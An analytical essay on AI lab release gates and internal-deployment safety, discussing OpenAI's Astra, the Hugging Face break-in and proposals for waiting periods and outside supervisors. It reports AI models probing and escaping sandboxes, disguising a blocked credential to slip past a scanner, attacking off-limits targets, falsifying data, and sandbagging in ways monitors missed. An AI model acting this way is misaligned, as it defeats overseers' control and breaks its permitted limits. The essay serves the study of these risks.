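OpenAI had to address the risks that people might use Astra to attack computer systems and that Astra might do so without being asked. The headline figure for the first risk comes from a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that other models had written to get around refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

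The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. As OpenAI points out, the earlier GPT models were bound to do badly because the attacking models had worked to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which makes the result more convincing, but the other half presumably came from attackers that had supplied some. And 91.5% offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59).

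But the released product adds classifiers and account checks to the refusal training. The test left these out, and results for the whole system were better. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would get past all the layers and leave the model competent enough to be dangerous, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to give forbidden help, and the company added protections against them before launch.

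OpenAI built a "honeypot" test to check for danger from the model itself. Testers gave a model an extremely hard cybersecurity exercise and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. A well-behaved model leaves the easier target alone however often it fails at the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not designed any training specifically for this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

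The system card also reports a less reassuring result from a related UK AISI test. UK AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI could not tell how far this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. Either way, Astra's clean record on the honeypot test did not hold in a fairly similar situation. OpenAI cautions that the honeypot test covers two planted services during unusually hard exercises and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

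Apollo Research had three days to test what the system card calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

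### A model that is harder to monitor

Before a model like Astra acts, it writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought. Monitoring systems check this text for signs that the model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that accompanied the launch, discloses that this monitoring now works less well because Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

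UK AISI measured part of the change. It found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

A decision to release a model because it tested below a threshold assumes that the model was trying, and for Astra this assumption is hard to check. In an OpenAI experiment, researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra ever tried this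 unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

There was no sign that Astra does this unprompted. When researchers instructed it to target the honeypot, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Astra also seemed unable to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so any secret plan would probably have to be simple enough to work out without writing it down.

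OpenAI released the model anyway because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and its tests showed that alignment had improved. This argument is reasonable if the evidence for better alignment does not depend on the chain of thought, but some of it does. In the largest comparison, OpenAI simulated how each model would handle 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI judged misalignment in that comparison by reading the chain of thought, so part of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there. The honeypot result doesn't have this weakness, because the graders looked at what the model did.

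On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations. The change log now includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The public cannot tell whether leadership had seen that caveat when it approved the launch.

### Was the condition for resuming circular?

OpenAI had long committed to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level while it worked out further protections. Under the Preparedness Framework, development could continue once OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it had not published that standard. The rule can be criticized as circular, because OpenAI itself would decide when its safeguards were good enough. Even if the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee followed the procedure exactly, outsiders would not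 know what standard the model and its safeguards had met.

On August 7 this objection was largely right, because OpenAI listed kinds of controls, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, without saying how strong they had to be.

The August 18 announcement was more specific. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI had also designed its networks so that a break-in at one point would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. The charge of circularity mostly fails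 for monitoring and security, because an auditor could check these measures, OpenAI published them ten days before it restarted the large run, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

In August, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with the large training run. In September, it reported that it had set "higher bars" for the safety and security of the training environment, but it did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

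Under OpenAI's framework, the test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI published many results but no score that would have blocked the launch, so nobody outside the company knows whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough. It does publish thresholds for some tests of dangerous capability. The system card sets one at 54% on a biology test, because that is what a scientist at the 80th percentile scored. OpenAI could do the same for safeguards. Attackers would learn very little from a minimum refusal rate, though an exact description of a safeguard might help them.

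In the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, companies also tended to promise to develop protections rather than specify them in advance. A company may well not know what protections a future model will need, but by August 28 OpenAI already had Astra and had spent three weeks considering what protections it needed.

### When testers have doubts and the numbers look good

Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had handled uncertainty in the opposite way. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

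By that account, the update scored well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so they had no figures to support their concern. The company relied on the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

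The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new reward made user approval a risky guide, because people often like agreement, and a model trained partly on their approval would tend to do well in a trial that also measured their approval.

OpenAI stopped work on Astra because it lacked proof that the model was below the threshold, but it went ahead with the GPT-4o update because the doubters lacked proof of a problem. The Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, so an update that changed a chatbot's personality did not have to go through the framework's stricter process. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative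 and the measurements looked good.

The update did not change the name GPT-4o either, and many users found out from the way the model talked to them that something was different.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the GPT-4o case, the testers voiced concerns and the company overruled them. A release gate also fails if people with doubts keep quiet, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised that possibility.

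OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement on October 9, reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

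The researchers reject this. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

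They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The first two oversee and advise on releases. In it, they warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

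Public information is not enough to determine who is right. That would require knowing the text of the policy, what material the three shared, and what their managers had authorised. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a fair confidentiality rule and enforce it in a way that frightens people who have not broken it.

Still, the chilling effect the researchers describe would matter for release decisions even if OpenAI is right about the breach. The Safety Advisory Group works from reports that staff write, and outside evaluators rely on staff to point out problems because evaluators with a few weeks of access will not know where to look. If staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, careful employees will talk to evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this risk with a written rule on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

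### How outsiders grade the companies' rules

Two independent groups have graded the companies' safety arrangements, and both found little to praise. In the July 2026 edition of the index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The three companies that failed overall were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

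Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked only at published safety frameworks, scoring twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

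The totals are low partly because the companies are measured against standards from industries like aviation, which has had decades to develop its rules. The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because naming a risk officer or giving auditors a role does not depend on solving any open problem in AI research, and other industries have long done both. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%, the widest such gap in the study.

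These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company could score well for a process it ignores, or badly because nobody has described the careful work its staff do.

The index also criticises companies for retreating from promises to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment. Axios quoted its argument that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of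 severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful company gives the others time to catch up. But it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, and a company whose own launch is late can easily cite a rival's launch as a justification. OpenAI provided evidence against the argument in August 2026, when it paused training for two weeks and delayed its largest run for longer, without waiting for other companies to join it. The panel's grades do not reflect this because it stopped gathering evidence on June 3.

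### An outside party with the power to stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the fact that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop do not all belong to the same party. Companies build models and decide whether to release them, while outside evaluators can inspect the models and warn of problems. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI committed to doing the same. Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan lacks three features that make bank supervision work: the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has known steps for escalating a concern, and the last step is a power to act.

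Their proposal adds these. An independent team would work inside each laboratory, paid from a fund to which all participating laboratories contribute. It would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. They could halt only actions on a short published list:

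- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed-off test environment.

A contract could set this up without a new law, though they think that only legislation would make it last.

The proposal has several weak points, some of which its authors raise. The supervisor would still depend on the laboratory for information and expertise. Someone would also have to watch the supervisor, and the authors accept that no arrangement fully solves this problem. A binding stop would hurt the first laboratory to accept it if its rivals did not. A supervisor with real powers may also hesitate to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had taken many measures against it, but had not used its strongest power by the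 time the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A review of fifty older mechanisms, such as the football referee and the second signature on a payment, aimed to show that small beginnings can grow. It found that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the list probably leaves out rules that started small and came to nothing.

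For now they ask only that companies answer questions in public, including who inside can stop a release and who is accountable for approving it. A proper answer would name the decision maker, give a date and a number that someone else could check, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's account of Astra meets about half of this standard. It gives dates, many test results and an actual pause, but it attributes the approval to "leadership" rather than to a person. It also omits how many decisions changed because someone challenged them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number.

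## Checks before a model is used inside the company

Someone with the power to block a release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI was not trying to release anything. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running its models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking ability. The models got round the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. 日本時事新聞 reported that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

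### What a gate at release misses

METR had warned about this eighteen months earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It contrasts AI with cars and toys, which companies test before sale because they mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company.

A gate before staff use comes too late to guard against theft, because the risk begins as soon as training produces a model worth stealing. The risk lasts as long as the file exists. Withdrawing a model from staff ends the risks of using it, but a thief can still take the weights from storage. To address this, METR said companies should secure their weights before they develop more powerful models.

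An employee could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, before anyone had tested it. Agents doing the company's work could pursue goals that nobody gave them. METR suggested that such agents might sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers, possibly during training. It still considered testing before release necessary, but wanted companies to at least test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely internally.

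METR's argument in January 2025 was mostly about what could happen, and it cited no incidents. The July break-in is now a documented case of the danger from agents. Companies have also kept some of their strongest models from the public for months. Anthropic, for example, had held back Claude Mythos for four months when *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warned against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

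According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Another gate would not necessarily solve this problem, because a company that underestimates a model may also decide that the model doesn't need a review.

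### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic delayed wide internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours so that researchers could test its alignment. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems when employees used it there. The researchers found nothing they thought should prevent wider internal use, which began before the end of the month.

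Anthropic later reported that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only after the review, when people were using the model. As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose a model does something alarming in one task out of 20,000, and testers run 3,000 tasks in a day. They have about a 14% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − e^(−3,000/20,000) ≈ 0.14). If 2,000 employees then give the model ten tasks a day each, someone will encounter the behaviour about once a day.

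A one-day review also can't include tasks that take longer than a day, and some of the worst behaviour may come late in long tasks. Anthropic reviewed an early version, so the result did not automatically apply to later checkpoints.

The review was still worth doing. A model that misbehaved in 1% of tasks would probably have done so about 30 times in those 3,000 tests, and Anthropic would have found out before thousands of people connected it to their work. The first weeks of staff use are in effect part of the test for rarer misbehaviour, so the company needs to watch the model closely and be ready to withdraw it.

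### What OpenAI found after its tests had passed a model

OpenAI had to withdraw a model from internal use in the first half of 2026. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to fail in ways the company's tests had not covered.

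In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so a competitor's model used an idea from a model that OpenAI had not released.

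In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

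The replay shows that the repair worked on failures OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with the known ones in mind. The severity ratings are also somewhat lenient. One "low-severity" action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

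### From research to staff use

According to OpenAI's November 2026 account of its three stages, most of the new checks happen when a model leaves the isolated research environment. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. 日本時事新聞 describes two kinds of alignment test. One looks for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. The other replays records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to measure how the model tends to behave. The safety review between stages follows these tests.

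| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it in real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The company offers it widely to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

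The rules partly address METR's concern about insiders. Employees are subject to the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers as the public, and OpenAI monitors everything they do with a frontier model. But staff who run tests with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, still have a more dangerous tool than any customer. The rules also leave some doubt about who examines the decisions made at each stage, because the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them but is not required to.

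OpenAI prioritizes isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm there. Research can also involve larger set-ups than customers normally use, and OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow.

The isolation failed again on September 20, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the control doesn't shorten the time before the order, it would have saved very little of the two and a half hours in September. More usefully, the work now stops automatically when the monitor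 detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Safety cases for training runs

These incidents happened during testing and training, before any gate on staff use. In its guidelines of September 28, 2026, OpenAI therefore asks for a written safety argument before a company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The argument has to cover the model's alignment training, isolation and monitoring.

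The process is stricter than the one for releases. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, someone who did not write the argument writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. For a release, by contrast, OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

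A veto only helps if the person who holds it sees the danger. Pachocki, the chief scientist, is one of the reviewers and has said that the company underestimated the model that escaped. This makes the dissent report the best part of the guidelines, since it gives someone the job of finding what the others have missed. Its value will depend on whether that person can write a damning report without harming their career, which is uncertain after the dismissals in October.

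Under the guidelines, if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety argument for approved runs, such as a new security flaw, the company should begin a plan to pause every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Companies should keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity so that investigators can work out what happened.

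The guidelines also call for something close to a lineage record. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a company should be able to easily identify every use it has made of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such a record, it could shut down the misaligned model but keep using others that had learned from it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

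### A waiting period that starts with a hash

OpenAI's gates depend on its own judgement of whether a model is ready. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that an outsider could check. A company would send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or a model's memory, take longer to find.

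The company could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. Anna Wang considered blocking further training as well, but thought companies would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements in method would also accumulate during the delay and then arrive all at once.

The rule covers a "model family" as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. The rule also sets a minimum level of capability, so that harmless models stay exempt. A company that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty, which the proposal does not specify.

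The baseline is a good choice because, like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, it does not change with each new model. It changes only after a model has completed the required period, so small improvements add up and eventually trigger the rule.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, and only to deal with a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when its developer has just trained a version that could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or withdraw the permission. These limits make the permission hard to abuse, but the company would be using an untested model during a crisis, when people have the least time to supervise it.

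The rule would have caught checkpoint B in the earlier example. If the company had filed each hash on the day it saved the checkpoint, its staff could have used A from March 11 and B from March 28, but customers got B on March 20. A law based on the proposal would need to cover external deployment explicitly, or customers could legally receive a model like B eight days before the company's employees could use it.

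### Costs and loopholes

The rule's most awkward drawback is that it can penalise a company for fixing a problem. Suppose testers discover on the ninth day that a model sometimes deletes files without permission. The company trains it for another day and saves a better version, but the new file has a new hash, so employees can't use it until the twentieth day. The flawed version becomes available on the tenth, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to use it instead.

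Anna Wang mentions a possible workaround, starting the clock from any checkpoint similar enough to the one the company finally uses. But then someone has to decide what counts as similar enough, and the rule loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

Ten days is also short for outside testers. It contains six to eight working days, far fewer than the twenty in the EU's Code of Practice. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active testing.

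A company could also complete the ten-day wait without doing much testing. Filing a hash takes almost no effort, so the company could register hundreds of checkpoints, test a few, and later pick any one that had completed the wait. An auditor can easily confirm that ten days have passed, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company tested the model well in that time. The auditor would also need a way to check that the registered file is the one the company is running.

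The rule doesn't cover a model that behaves worse than its predecessor but is no more capable, because only greater capability triggers the wait. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic would probably not have triggered it. Safety testing is also exempt, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. The rule also doesn't protect the weights from theft. Companies need to combine it with strong isolation and security.

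It is easier to estimate, at least roughly, how much a wait would slow a company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, includes "speed limits" on AI development among five principles for legislation. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. The wait is mainly meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly, whereas Anna Wang's rule is mainly about testing and also blocks every other internal use.

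Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock present this as a weakness, since Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A small delay is an advantage for anyone who mainly wants time to test, because a ten-day wait would presumably set a company back by about a month or less. These figures come from a single forecasting model and could be well off.

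elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such waits with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. They slightly prefer the cap, which would slow development immediately, and would ideally have both. As a safety check on a particular model, however, a cap does nothing. A company could stay well under it and give its staff a checkpoint that nobody had tested.

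### Only models that the public can use

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders would then know roughly how capable a company's internal models were. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), combines this rule with Amodei's waiting period, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days.

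AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the argument that releasing a powerful model is risky, because users may get round its safeguards, but letting it build the next generation of AI is riskier. By this argument, a company should release the model first, and if it isn't confident enough to do that, it shouldn't use the model to build the next generation.

The argument is strong when the worry is the model's own behaviour. Millions of users will find failures that the company's testers and employees missed, and the 90 days would give the company a chance to fix them before the model influences its successors. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model might be very good at designing pathogens and still be honest in its work for a few hundred closely monitored researchers. Releasing that model would help people who want to make a biological weapon, and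 would tell the company little about whether it could trust the model with its code.

A model that has proved safe in public use may still be unsafe inside the company. An employee's agent may be able to edit the software that trains the next model, which a customer's agent normally cannot do. The company might also release the model behind strict classifiers and give its researchers the same weights without them. Under Brinton's rule, both versions would count as the same model, even though the public had used only the one with classifiers.

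| | Anna Wang's rule | Brinton's rule | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | All internal use except safety testing | Use for the company's AI research | Use for building the next model |
| When the restriction ends | 10 days after the company files the hash, perhaps rising to 90 | When the model is public | After 90 days of public use |
| Who finds the problems | Testers | The public | The public |
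| Main weakness | The days may pass without good testing | It creates pressure to release dangerous models | It creates pressure to release dangerous models |

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios did not establish what share of employees hold these views.

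OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the company may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. METR made the same argument about internal models in January 2025, and Anthropic now makes it as a company that has such a model. If the models are hard to control in tests, keeping them from the public removes the danger from malicious customers but leaves the models near the company's source code, its weights and the training of their successors.

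## Limited release and withdrawal

A company can let a few chosen organisations use a model, offer it to the public with some abilities blocked, or release it widely and monitor what happens. It can also withdraw a model after release. These choices differ in which mistakes the company can still correct, so reviewers at a gate should ask what they could do if their approval turned out to be wrong.

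### What a developer can still undo

All of these options depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Customers of a hosted model send requests to computers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and never receive the weights themselves. The developer can therefore cut off a customer's access or make every later request pass through a new classifier.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. The developer can delete the download page, but not the copies on other people's machines. Someone with a copy can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can fine-tune it to weaken its refusal training. A corrected version protects only the people who choose to install it.

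| Outcome at the gate | What the developer can still do | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners | Cut off a partner or change the terms | Whatever partners have already done with the model |
| Release with some abilities blocked | Tighten or loosen the block without retraining | Answers that got past the block |
| Release with monitoring | Stop a task or close an account | Harm done before anyone noticed |
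| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Restore it later, with or without changes | Past answers, and other models trained on them |
| Publication of the weights | Publish a better version | Every copy already downloaded |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the same skill could speed up attacks if the model became broadly available. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations.

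Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model. The policy would therefore have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic withheld it at its own discretion.

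Discretion is useful because it can address a danger that a policy leaves out. But Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking this policy, and it remained free to do so later without amending the policy.

### Was partner access a public deployment?

Some launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. This led to a dispute about whether Anthropic had published its risk analysis too late.

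The version of the policy in force from February 24 to April 2 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of risks "when we publicly deploy a model" that it judged significantly more capable than the models in its latest Risk Report. The policy did not define "publicly deploy". Anthropic published the discussion on April 7, so if the launch partners' early access counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

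The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that giving the model to launch partners counted as a public deployment. According to the post, Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment even though only selected organisations got the model, and there is no principled reason to count the 40 later organisations but not the launch partners. The post proposes counting any use outside Anthropic.

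One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the general public can use the model. On that reading, the duty never applied to Mythos Preview, and the system card passage that suggests otherwise may have been left over from an earlier draft. Another commenter was impatient with this defence and thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it did not want people to hold it to them.

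The system card gives the critics some support, because Anthropic describes the duty there as applying "if we release a model" of this kind and also uses "release" for giving the model to a small number of partners. But this wording loosely paraphrases the policy, which says "publicly". Publication on April 7 also does not prove that Anthropic thought it had to publish, because the policy lets it cover additional models voluntarily. Either reading of "publicly" is defensible, but it is hard to find one under which the duty began exactly on April 7.

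Anthropic's second duty was to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview widely on February 24, after the 24-hour review. If Anthropic had made that determination the same day, the discussion would have been due in late March. But the policy set no deadline for the determination, and Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not amount to a significant increase. The post describes this second charge as unclear.

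Anthropic has apparently not answered either charge in public. It revised the rules on these publications in May, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still does not define "publicly deploy". The missing definition matters because the number of users is a poor guide to the risk. A few vetted companies are much less likely than the public to misuse a model. But if the model itself misbehaves, it could do more damage inside companies whose software runs much of the internet than it could when used by most ordinary customers.

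### One set of weights, two products

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model that was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, offering the same weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for distillation attempts, and for work on building frontier AI models.

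According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, when one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default but can opt in to the same switch to Opus 4.8. On cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore scored about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests such as writing exploits.

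Anthropic judged the same weights safe for the public behind one set of safeguards and safe for selected partners behind another, so approval of "the model" would be ambiguous. Both products would have the same hash of the weights file, so a record with only that hash could not show which product a customer was using. The record also needs to identify the classifiers, their settings and who has access.

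The safeguards can also change without a change to the model's weights. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic recorded in the system card's changelog that it had changed how Fable 5 handles requests about building frontier models. Nothing in the entry suggests that the weights changed.

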